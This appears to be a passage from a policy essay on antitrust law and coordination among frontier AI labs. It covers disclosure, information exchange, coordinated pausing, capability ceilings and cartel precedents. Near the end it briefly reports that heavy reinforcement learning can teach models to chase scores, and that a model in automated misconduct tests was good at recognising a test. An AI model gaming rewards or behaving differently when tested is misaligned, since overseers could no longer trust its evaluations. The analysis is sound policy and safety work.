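On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, and they did not publish their methods. They supported the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect. They planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

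This looks much more like vulnerability disclosure than like the truck cartel. The danger is specific, and many people outside the two companies need time to replace the affected cryptography. Acting together also had a safety purpose, because if one lab had announced its discovery alone, the other might have felt pressure to prove it had made the same one, perhaps by publishing more than was safe. The government's involvement also makes a private commercial scheme less likely, although consulting an agency doesn't exempt rivals from antitrust law. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the labs and the government coordinating their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

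Anthropic's earlier conduct supports this reading. In July 2026 it published two attacks on cryptography without OpenAI, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the AES cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained both in detail and noted that neither affected any system in use, so nobody needed time to prepare. Anthropic withheld its methods in the later case, when many people did need time.

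A competition authority would still have some questions about the December statement. The two labs gave no date for publishing their methods, and they withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long they waited. They also didn't say when they began talking to each other. Both are adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If they agreed on those safeguards together, they set a small capability limit, and a cryptographer with a good reason to do such work may get less help from both labs. That seems a minor drawback, and nothing in the statement concerns prices or product launches.

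### Telling protection from commerce

An end date alone is a poor test. The truck makers' delay had one, because the law fixed the date by which they had to sell cleaner engines. But their delay didn't reduce any danger, and nobody outside the cartel needed the time.

| Feature | Truck cartel | Software flaw | Cryptography findings | Four labs' launch promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific danger | None | A known flaw | Known weaknesses | None named |
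| End date | When the law required cleaner engines | Often 90 days | None for the methods | 30 days for notice, but the common date could move |
| Outsiders who need the time | None | Software makers and users | Anyone who must replace the affected cryptography | Possibly safety testers |
| What customers wait for | Cleaner trucks | Details of the flaw | Details of the methods | Better models |

A delay looks commercial if it lasts until rivals are ready, covers every product regardless of danger, or comes with talks about price. Internal documents can also show a commercial motive. In another part of the Berkey case, General Electric had invented a new camera flash and told Kodak in early 1971 that it could reach full production within two years. Kodak wanted to get the most out of its existing models first, so it advised delay and urged General Electric to make a show of progress, even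 if it only painted "the red base black". The companies later signed a contract that set a target of launching in 1975 and kept the design secret from other camera makers.

The Second Circuit held that a jury could find that customers had waited two years just to suit Kodak, with no technical justification. It upheld the finding that Kodak had broken section 1 of the Sherman Act. The court used the rule of reason, partly because the two companies, unlike frontier labs, were not direct competitors. It also let the jury consider whether telling other camera makers about the flash would have been less restrictive. Notice can therefore help competition when it reaches firms outside the group, as Ethyl's notices helped refiners who wanted to shop around.

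Safety claims deserve this kind of scrutiny. One antitrust expert warned in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American business lobby, that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But requiring a specific danger would be too strict for a waiting period meant to find dangers that nobody has noticed yet. A court or regulator could instead ask whether somebody independent uses the time for testing, and whether a model that passes can go on sale without waiting for its rivals.

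The four labs' promise would do badly on that second question, because a lab with a thoroughly tested model would still have to wait for the common date. Each lab could instead wait 30 days after finishing a model and give notice only to a government agency or an outside evaluator. Lab A would then keep its 45-day lead, and lab B would learn of the launch at the same time as customers.

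## Disclosing training plans to rivals

With a month's notice of a launch, a rival can prepare a price cut but not much else. The training plans that the four labs send one another every quarter would give it far more time. A lab may be more willing to hold back if it can see that its rivals have no large run planned, but those rivals can also see from its own plan what it expects to sell next year.

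### What a plan reveals

| Item | Value for safety | Value to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power booked | High: shows whether a run would break a limit on training compute | High: shows how much the lab is investing and how much capacity it will have left for customers |
| Start and end dates | Moderate: testers know when to be ready | High: the end date is a good guide to the launch date |
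| Expected capability | High for dangerous abilities, low for others | High, especially for abilities that customers pay for |
| Intended products | Low | Very high |

The labs could leave intended products out of the plans they share, with almost no loss to safety. They could also disclose only the expected capabilities that bear on safety. For example, a lab can warn that its next model may be good at finding software flaws without saying how well it will do bookkeeping. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of details that could soften competition if labs exchanged them during safety work.

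Computing power is harder to disclose safely because rivals could use the same number to check compliance with the agreed limit and to collude. But they don't need the number to check compliance. An auditor could review all four labs' plans and tell the labs only whether every run was below the limit.

### The detection-lag calculation

Suppose the four labs are colluding on price, and one secretly offers discounts to business customers. Let L be the detection lag in quarters, and let x be the effective discount factor, which combines the lab's patience with the innovation hazard. The cheater earns D in each of the first L quarters and P in every quarter after that. The first L quarters make up a share 1 − xᴸ of the present value of a steady income, and the later quarters make up the remaining xᴸ. The lab therefore keeps colluding if:

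C ≥ (1 − xᴸ)D + xᴸP

Rearranging gives xᴸ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P), which for the four labs is xᴸ ≥ 0.75. Under the capability ceiling, where x = 0.9025, collusion could survive a lag of two quarters but not three. The table shows the longest lag that collusion can survive at a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter.

| Innovation hazard per quarter | Effective discount factor | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
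| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 8.4 months |
| 0.10 | 0.855 | 5.5 months |
| 0.25 | 0.7125 | 2.5 months |

If disclosing training plans let rivals detect a discount after six months instead of nine, collusion would become possible in the first row, but the outcome in the other two would not change.

A training plan could give rivals indirect evidence of a secret discount. For example, a lab with 100,000 chips might use 60,000 for training and 40,000 to serve customers. If a secret discount increases its customers' usage by a quarter, the lab needs another 10,000 chips to serve them. Unless it can rent more, it has to shrink its next training run to 50,000 chips, and rivals will see this in its plan. But the lab might also plan a smaller run because it has found a more efficient training method or because its free service has become more popular. The plan doesn't show the discount itself, which remains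 in a private contract. A rival would probably learn more from the customer, who has good reason to mention a better offer.

The objection that training plans reveal research and not discounts is largely right about collusion on price, but it is much weaker if the labs have tacitly stopped competing on quality. A lab would then cheat by starting a big training run, which a disclosed plan would reveal before any customer had seen the model. Suppose training and testing take three quarters. Without disclosure, rivals learn of the model at launch and need another three quarters to match it. With disclosure, they can start their own runs at the same time, so the first lab has little to gain from its investment. A capability ceiling relies on the same mechanism, since each lab keeps to it partly because the others would notice a breach and respond. If an auditor reported only runs above the ceiling,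 the labs would learn of breaches but could still surprise one another with models below it.

Disclosed plans that showed no launch coming would give the labs less reason to cut prices, but a lab that saw a rival's launch coming in March might start cutting them in January. Overall, disclosure could strengthen or weaken price collusion.

### American cases on information exchange

In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the US Supreme Court held that an "Open Competition Plan" among 365 hardwood producers violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, even though they had made no explicit agreement on prices or output. The producers accounted for about a third of national output. They sent a central office daily sales reports, along with price lists and figures for stocks and production, and the office circulated the details to all of them. The office also asked each producer how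 much it expected to make in the next two months, and its manager repeatedly warned members against overproduction.

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States*, the Court allowed an information exchange among producers who held most of their market. Their association circulated average costs, freight rates, and figures for sales and past stocks. The sales figures covered only completed sales, and the association made its statistics public. The government had not shown that the producers used the information to coordinate prices.

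*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned 18 makers of cardboard boxes that supplied about 90% of the south-eastern US market. When one of them asked a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered, expecting the same in return. The companies exchanged prices only occasionally and remained free to charge what they liked. Between 1955 and 1963 the number of makers in the region grew from 30 to 51, and prices were falling. The Supreme Court still condemned the exchange because it had limited price competition for a product that varied little between makers. AI labs that exchanged prices could not rely on falling prices as a complete defence either.

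*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) made the law more flexible. Plasterboard manufacturers had been phoning one another to check the prices that customers claimed to have been offered. The Court said that exchanging price information isn't illegal per se, because it can sometimes make a market more competitive. It said judges should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanging current prices carries the greatest risk to competition.

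The Second Circuit used this approach in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). An employee alleged that 14 oil companies, which employed 80% to 90% of the industry's professional and technical staff, had exchanged detailed salary data and met to discuss it. The data included plans for future pay, and employees couldn't see it. The complaint didn't allege that the companies had agreed on salaries, but the court allowed the case to proceed because the exchange itself might have held pay down. The court regarded information about the future as more dangerous than information about the past, and figures for particular firms as more dangerous than broad averages. Publishing the data would have counted in the companies' favour.

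A private exchange of training plans among four labs looks bad by these standards because there are few sellers, the information concerns the future, each lab can tell whose plan it is reading, and customers can't see the plans. In the labs' favour, the plans contain no prices, and AI models differ more than cardboard boxes do. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would still need evidence of harm.

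### Tractors and the EU guidelines

The EU's main precedent did not involve prices either. Eight suppliers with almost 90% of the British tractor market exchanged data from official registration forms. Each could see how many tractors its rivals had sold, by model and small geographical area. If a supplier had gained customers through secret discounts, its rivals would soon have seen the gain in the figures, much as Stigler's theory would predict.

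The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992 without showing that prices had risen, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998. The Commission reasoned that in such a concentrated market the data removed much of the uncertainty that keeps suppliers competing. The exchange also put outsiders at a disadvantage, because a supplier had to reveal its own sales to get the others'. The Commission did not object to sharing individual firms' figures once they were more than a year old.

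Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the age at which data becomes harmless depends on the market, including how often firms renegotiate prices. Aggregated data is usually safer, but less so when there are few firms. Information counts as genuinely public only if customers and competitors can obtain it equally easily. A firm can also raise competition concerns by disclosing its plans to a rival that simply accepts the information.

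The guidelines list exchanges that the Commission may treat as restrictions by object, including those about future production capacity, business strategy, and future product features that matter to customers. A training plan could contain all three, so the Commission might not have to prove that the four labs' exchange had harmed customers.

### Chicken reports and rent software

The Justice Department has recently settled two cases about information exchanges run through an outside company. One was with Agri Stats, which compiles data from meat processors into reports comparing their prices, costs and production. The department sued it in 2023 over its reports on chicken, pork and turkey. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) notes that US enforcers rarely challenge an exchange for its own effects, rather than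 using it as evidence of price-fixing.

Agri Stats hid some processors' details, but the complaint in Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) alleges that subscribers could still forecast one another's plans. In 2009 the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors that increasing production made no sense, because Agri Stats data suggested that "nobody's going to ramp up". Some processors would contribute their data only if particular competitors did too. Agri Stats also audited the data, which made it harder for a processor to mislead its rivals.

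An auditor who passes AI labs' training plans to one another makes the exchange more dangerous, because each lab can trust what it reads.

Marc Rysman, the Department of Justice's economist, compared prices before and after Agri Stats suspended some of its reports. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, after allowing for other influences. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% when Agri Stats began reporting on bacon, and fell by about 8.6% when it stopped. The parties settled shortly before trial, so no court weighed these estimates against Agri Stats' evidence.

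According to the same document, exchanging information about production methods can help inefficient firms improve, but firms have less reason to invest in innovation if rivals can quickly copy them. This concern about copying applies directly to training plans.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data to make its recommendations, and that this pushed rents up. RealPage denies wrongdoing and has defended its use of aggregated and anonymised data.

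| | Agri Stats | RealPage |
|---|---|---|
| Price information | No sales reports for processors | No private data from competing landlords when the software recommends a rent, with narrow exceptions |
| Age of data | At least 45 days on average, and 90 days after a production decision | At least 12 months, and not from a current lease, when training the software's models |
| Aggregation | Mostly industry averages; for the main reports, at least three processors, none with over 70% of the data | Models can't distinguish areas smaller than a state, or smaller than the country for new models |
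| Outsiders' access | Anyone can buy most reports | Competitors' private data stays out of the product |

The gap between 45 days and 12 months reflects how the two markets work. As the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains, 12 months is the most common lease length, so a rent agreed six months ago is often still being paid. Many large AI customers also make year-long spending commitments. A discount could therefore still be in force months after it was agreed, and data on AI contracts would need to be more than a year old to be reasonably safe.

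Training plans are even more sensitive, because they describe decisions that a lab hasn't carried out yet. Even the 90-day rule for production decisions might not be enough, since a large run could still be under way three months after the lab approved it. Labs would do better to wait until the model is on sale before disclosing its training plan.

Averages and totals don't hide each lab's plans well when there are so few labs. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published only their combined planned training compute, and that it was split in proportion to Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending (55, 31 and 9, respectively). The total would pass the 70% test, because Anthropic accounts for 58% of it. But OpenAI could subtract its own 31 and be left with 64, of which Anthropic's share is 86%, giving it a fairly good estimate of Anthropic's plans.

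A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). WSOC-TV reported that the state's own case was continuing. The Agri Stats settlement was still a proposal when the public comment period ended in August, and the court does not appear to have given final approval since. Agri Stats must follow the terms in the meantime.

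Critics of the Agri Stats settlement see a loophole. In Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, says that processors now have an incentive to share more data publicly. Buyers could at least see that data, but publication helps them only if they can use it, as the airline and container shipping cases showed. A business choosing between AI suppliers might benefit from knowing when better models are due. It would benefit much less from knowing how many chips a lab has booked, a figure rival labs would know how to interpret.

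### What the labs already share

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances", according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *FMF Information Sharing* gives examples that include methods of getting round a model's safeguards and attempts to corrupt its training data, but the categories it lists do not include training plans.

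Sharing a newly discovered flaw poses little risk to competition, because it helps each lab fix its product and reveals almost nothing about future prices or launches. Disclosing a capability advance is riskier. A warning that models of a certain kind can now help design a virus is useful to every lab, but if it concerns an unreleased model, it also reveals something about that model's quality and perhaps its launch date. The Forum has published few details of how the exchange works, as Felstead points out, so outsiders can't tell how its members handle such cases.

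In 2026 the exchange expanded into a more commercial subject. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three labs were using the Forum to share information about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The labs say the practice breaks their terms of service, and companies often work together against fraud. But the labs also gain if Chinese developers fall further behind, because cheap Chinese models limit what the labs can charge. Sharing details of how the copying works would be easier to defend than sharing details of particular customers or what they pay.

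In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their findings. Neither learned much about the other's future products. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. The companies had little official guidance, since the US antitrust agencies had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

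If antitrust law kept the two labs from testing each other's unreleased models, it made the testing less useful for safety, because tests help most before anyone can misuse a model. The antitrust concern is still legitimate, since a lab that spent two weeks testing a rival's next model would know how good it was and could guess when it would go on sale. An independent evaluator could run the same tests without telling the rival anything until launch. The labs would lose some of the benefit of each other's expertise, but they could recover part of it by giving the evaluator their tests.

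### Disclosure required by law

Labs that publish information because a law requires it have not made an agreement with one another. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. When they launch a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with its release date, its intended uses and a summary of their risk assessments. They may leave out trade secrets. Rivals see the published information no earlier than customers do. Developers also send a state agency summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the agency doesn't publish these summaries.

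The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring labs to disclose their training plans. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Labs book computing power in advance, so they may have to give notice before training is complete. The Commission publishes a list of models above the threshold but must protect business secrets.

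Labs can volunteer more than the law requires. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes how a developer might brief a government agency about a new capability or early safety test results. The four labs could send their full training plans to an agency in the same way. To get the reassurance they wanted from the exchange, they would also need the agency to tell them whether any lab planned to exceed the ceiling. Neither the California law nor the AI Act provides for that.

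## Monitoring, punishment and cheating in a safety coalition

Even if an agency warned the four labs that one of them planned to exceed the ceiling, the other three would have to decide how to respond. If they did nothing, the ceiling wouldn't last. Felstead worries that whatever makes a pause hold would also prove an agreement in court. An economist might add that the lysine and citric acid cartels had similar arrangements, with commitments, regular reports, a way of checking them, and payments from members who sold too much.

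A lab that wants to pause therefore gets conflicting advice. Its antitrust lawyer would tell it to decide alone, tell its rivals nothing and threaten nobody, but a pause on those terms would probably end as soon as one lab had a model worth launching. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, as quoted by Felstead, says a meaningful pause needs several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to confirm that the others have stopped. Such a pause also needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

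### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with similar models of their own.
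4. Researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Every step gives somebody a reason to cheat. Suppose lab A's new model is good at helping novices make a biological weapon. A loses a launch by failing the test, so it would have liked an easier one. Labs B, C and D must decide which of their own models are "similar", and B, which is two weeks from a launch, would much rather find that none are. A lab that discovers a fix in step 4 can share it, or keep it and return to the market first. The notice in step 3 also has commercial value, because three rivals learn from it that A has a model strong enough to fail.

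Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. The legal column below follows Felstead's analysis of section 1 of the Sherman Act.

| Version | Incentive to cheat | Who would notice | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing, under public pressure | High; a lab that carries on breaks no promise | Staff and journalists, or rivals at launch | Low if each lab really decides alone |
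| Contract between the labs | High, less any penalty in the contract | The evaluator, which tells the other labs | Highest; possibly illegal per se |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | High, less any penalty the auditor can impose | The auditor | Considerable, with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | Lower if fines are large | The regulator | None for obeying the law |

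Voluntary pausing has the worst record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

Courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that violate antitrust law, so a contract may not stop labs from cheating on a pausing agreement. If the agreement were illegal per se, lab A could not sue lab B for breaking it, and the contract would be strong evidence against both labs.

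Felstead suggests that labs might defend the shared auditor with an argument from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a college football association because some products can't exist without rules among rivals. The analogy is a stretch because labs already sell models without an agreement to pause, whereas a football league can't operate without common rules. A better, more practical defence is that the auditor can tell B to stop work on a certain type of model without revealing whose model failed or when that model was due to launch.

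### How a lab could cheat

Training a frontier model in complete secrecy would be difficult. The run takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers would all know something about it. A few sales managers can keep a price cartel secret, but a lab that broke a safety promise would depend on the silence of hundreds of employees, some of whom have signed petitions for a slowdown.

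Mislabelling a run would be easier. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including the hours each job takes on its chips, and have an independent auditor verify what it discloses. They don't think the basic version could withstand companies determined to cheat, but estimate that extra measures would keep the error to about 6%. The auditor would also need a definition of capabilities research that companies can't avoid by renaming projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress.

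A lab can also cheat by keeping a strong model off the market and using it internally. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives unusually good evidence of how far such a model can be ahead of those on sale. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote it in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed "common limits" on development. According to 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's best model on sale, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on an index that combines many capability tests, while an internal model from November scored 186.3. The 6.9-point difference is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

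A ceiling on releases would not stop Anthropic from using its internal model to write code and design experiments, which could put it further ahead when the ceiling rose. As remedies, Kaplan proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access much like an employee's, and a waiting period of some days before a lab uses a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators.

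A ceiling on training compute leaves labs free to race ahead with better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. A coalition that set its ceiling at 10²⁶ operations might therefore never detect a violation, because labs could stay competitive while complying.

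Pachocki's proposal avoids this problem by measuring the result of training. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text outside its training data. A lower loss usually means a more capable model, however many operations the training took. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

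One is that it misses whatever a model learns later through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. OpenAI's older models show how much this matters:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

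Labs could also make the loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but a company might change its training objective for good reasons and worsen the loss by accident, which makes it unclear what counts as cheating. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

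Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs into heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Members of price-fixing cartels similarly end up competing on service, but heavier reinforcement learning might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better, with misconduct scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at recognising a test.

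Labs have a commercial interest in how a coalition measures capability. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. A simple comparison of loss per token would therefore put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a compute ceiling might suit it. Disputes over quotas ended many cartels, and a coalition could easily have similar disputes over how to measure capability. The four labs' own ceiling, a test of automated AI research, would have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

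### Rivals outside the coalition

A ceiling should be easier to sustain than a collusive price, because breaking it is expensive. In the earlier example, a lab that trained a better model alone gained $30 million, but once the others did the same, every lab was $60 million worse off than under the ceiling. By the stability condition, the labs keep to the ceiling if their discount factor from one generation of models to the next is at least 30/(30 + 60), or about 0.33, compared with 0.75 for the collusive price.

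If outside developers take customers worth *y* million dollars from each lab in every generation that the ceiling lasts, and a lab can keep those customers only by training the better model, the threshold becomes (30 + *y*)/90.

| Each lab's loss to outsiders per generation | Required discount factor |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| $20 million | 0.56 |
| $40 million | 0.78 |
| $60 million | 1.00 |

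In the last row, holding back costs as much as an all-out race, so the ceiling would fail however patient the labs were. With nine months between generations and a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, the ceiling would hold for losses of up to about $47 million. If the labs took two generations to notice a secret run, that limit would fall to about $36 million.

The labs in this model care only about profit, but real labs might also care about harm. If each lab counts every model that a coalition member, including itself, trains above the ceiling as $20 million of harm, the threshold is only 0.47, even when outsiders cost each lab $60 million a generation. A coalition whose members care about harm therefore needs much less policing than one whose members care only about profit, though a lab can't easily tell which kind it has joined.

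Larsen and colleagues warn of an "overhang", in which researchers keep finding better algorithms during a pause and a lab that breaks the limit can use them all at once. The gain from cheating would then grow the longer labs comply, which doesn't normally happen in a price cartel. If it rose from $30 million to $90 million, the threshold would be 0.6 even without outsiders.

Sources disagree about how quickly outsiders would catch up. Dario Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym, says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. That would keep *y* low for a while. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland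 (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would probably need an international agreement.

### Punishing a lab that breaks its word

The calculation assumes that the other labs respond to a breach by training better models themselves. They have other options.

| Punishment | Cost to the cheater | Cost to the labs that punish | Effect on the public |
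|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | Lost revenue | Lost revenue | Cheaper models |
| Release race | Loss of its lead | Training costs and a share of the danger | More of the danger that the ceiling exists to prevent |
| Public blame | Trouble with staff, customers and regulators | Very little | Better information |
| Loss of access to shared work | Slower warning of attacks and flaws | Loss of the cheater's contributions | More flaws that nobody fixes |

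A release race would hurt the cheater most directly, but it is a strange threat for a safety coalition to make. If the labs believe that models above the ceiling could cause a catastrophe, answering one dangerous model with three more would increase the risk, so a cheater might bet that the others wouldn't follow through. The threat becomes less credible the more seriously the labs take the danger, although sincere labs also need it less.

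A price war does no such damage to safety, but labs that already compete hard on price can't credibly threaten one because they have little room to cut. A coalition that relied on price wars would first need prices above the competitive level. It would also need a legal justification for three companies cutting their prices together in response to a breach of a safety rule.

Public blame takes little effort and doesn't require an agreement. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is an example from November, though it came from Anthropic's critics, not its rivals. Twelve days later Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, but gave other reasons for it. Blame probably works best through employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies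 they turned down which responsible practice had brought them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few such messages, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. A lab that broke a public safety promise could expect similar pressure from recruits who turned it down and said why.

Excluding the cheater from shared work carries legal risk. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically (per se) illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete. A forum containing nearly all the frontier labs might fit that exception. Expulsion would also hurt everyone by keeping warnings about new attacks from a company with millions of users. The coalition could instead keep sharing warnings with the cheater and exclude it only from joint research.

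### Conditional promises

In a trigger strategy, a firm cooperates as long as everyone else does and switches to a set punishment once it sees a deviation. This deters rivals only if they know what counts as a deviation and expect the punishment to leave them worse off. The three largest labs have all published safety policies that depend in some way on what rivals do, so these policies can look like trigger strategies.

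OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, comes closest to setting a punishment for cheating. It allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has really changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause specifies a deviation, but the response is optional and does little to hurt the rival. It works more like a shop's promise to match a competitor's price. A lab that weakens its safeguards to win customers will win fewer if OpenAI can loosen its own in return, but OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits this effect.

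The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats its measures as recommendations for the industry and warns that adopting them may depend on whether others do the same. This leaves open what would count as a breach and what would follow. Anthropic's older policy had a footnote similar to OpenAI's clause. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Time magazine reported that the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. A rival could therefore end the delay by catching up.

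OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead notes that the charter doesn't define such a project, and that helping it would presumably require the rival's consent, which could turn a unilateral promise into an agreement.

These clauses have an obvious innocent explanation. A lab's safeguards prevent less harm when anyone can get the same capability elsewhere without safeguards. That would be a reason to include the clauses even if the lab had no interest in disciplining its rivals.

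In a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The company said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. According to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, it also wanted to be sure nobody could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

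Anthropic's offer isn't a trigger strategy either, because a trigger strategy usually starts with cooperation and the offer doesn't. If all four labs made the same offer, they might all pause, or they might all keep working while each waited for the others. Verification would help them trust a pause once it began, but someone would still have to choose a start date. The offer is also an expectation rather than a commitment, and it doesn't specify what Anthropic would do if a rival later resumed work.

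Critics doubted that Anthropic meant it. Fortune (2026) noted that the company, worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Outlook Business quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus as saying that Anthropic had no plan to take the option it was discussing. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still favoured a slower pace. Rivals who read both documents would have trouble predicting what Anthropic would do. That vagueness is useful to an antitrust defendant, but it also means that a threat or promise won't change rivals' behaviour much.

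### The light-bulb cartel

The Phoebus cartel is an example of a fully enforced limit on quality. In December 1924 the world's leading light-bulb makers, including Osram, Philips and companies linked to General Electric, formed an organisation in Geneva that divided up markets and set sales quotas. They also agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours, although many at the time lasted considerably longer.

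Each factory regularly sent samples to a central testing laboratory in Switzerland. If the bulbs lasted too long or not long enough, the factory paid a fine. The historian Markus Krajewski, who studied the cartel's records, found that the average life of members' standard bulbs fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 hours in 1933–34.

Some cartel members cheated by making bulbs for a slightly higher voltage than their customers' supply, so that the bulbs ran cooler and lasted longer. Such a bulb could pass a test at its marked voltage but last longer than the rule allowed in a customer's home. The cartel found out because it also tracked the voltages of the bulbs each member sold. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained that the practice was hurting the cartel's total sales.

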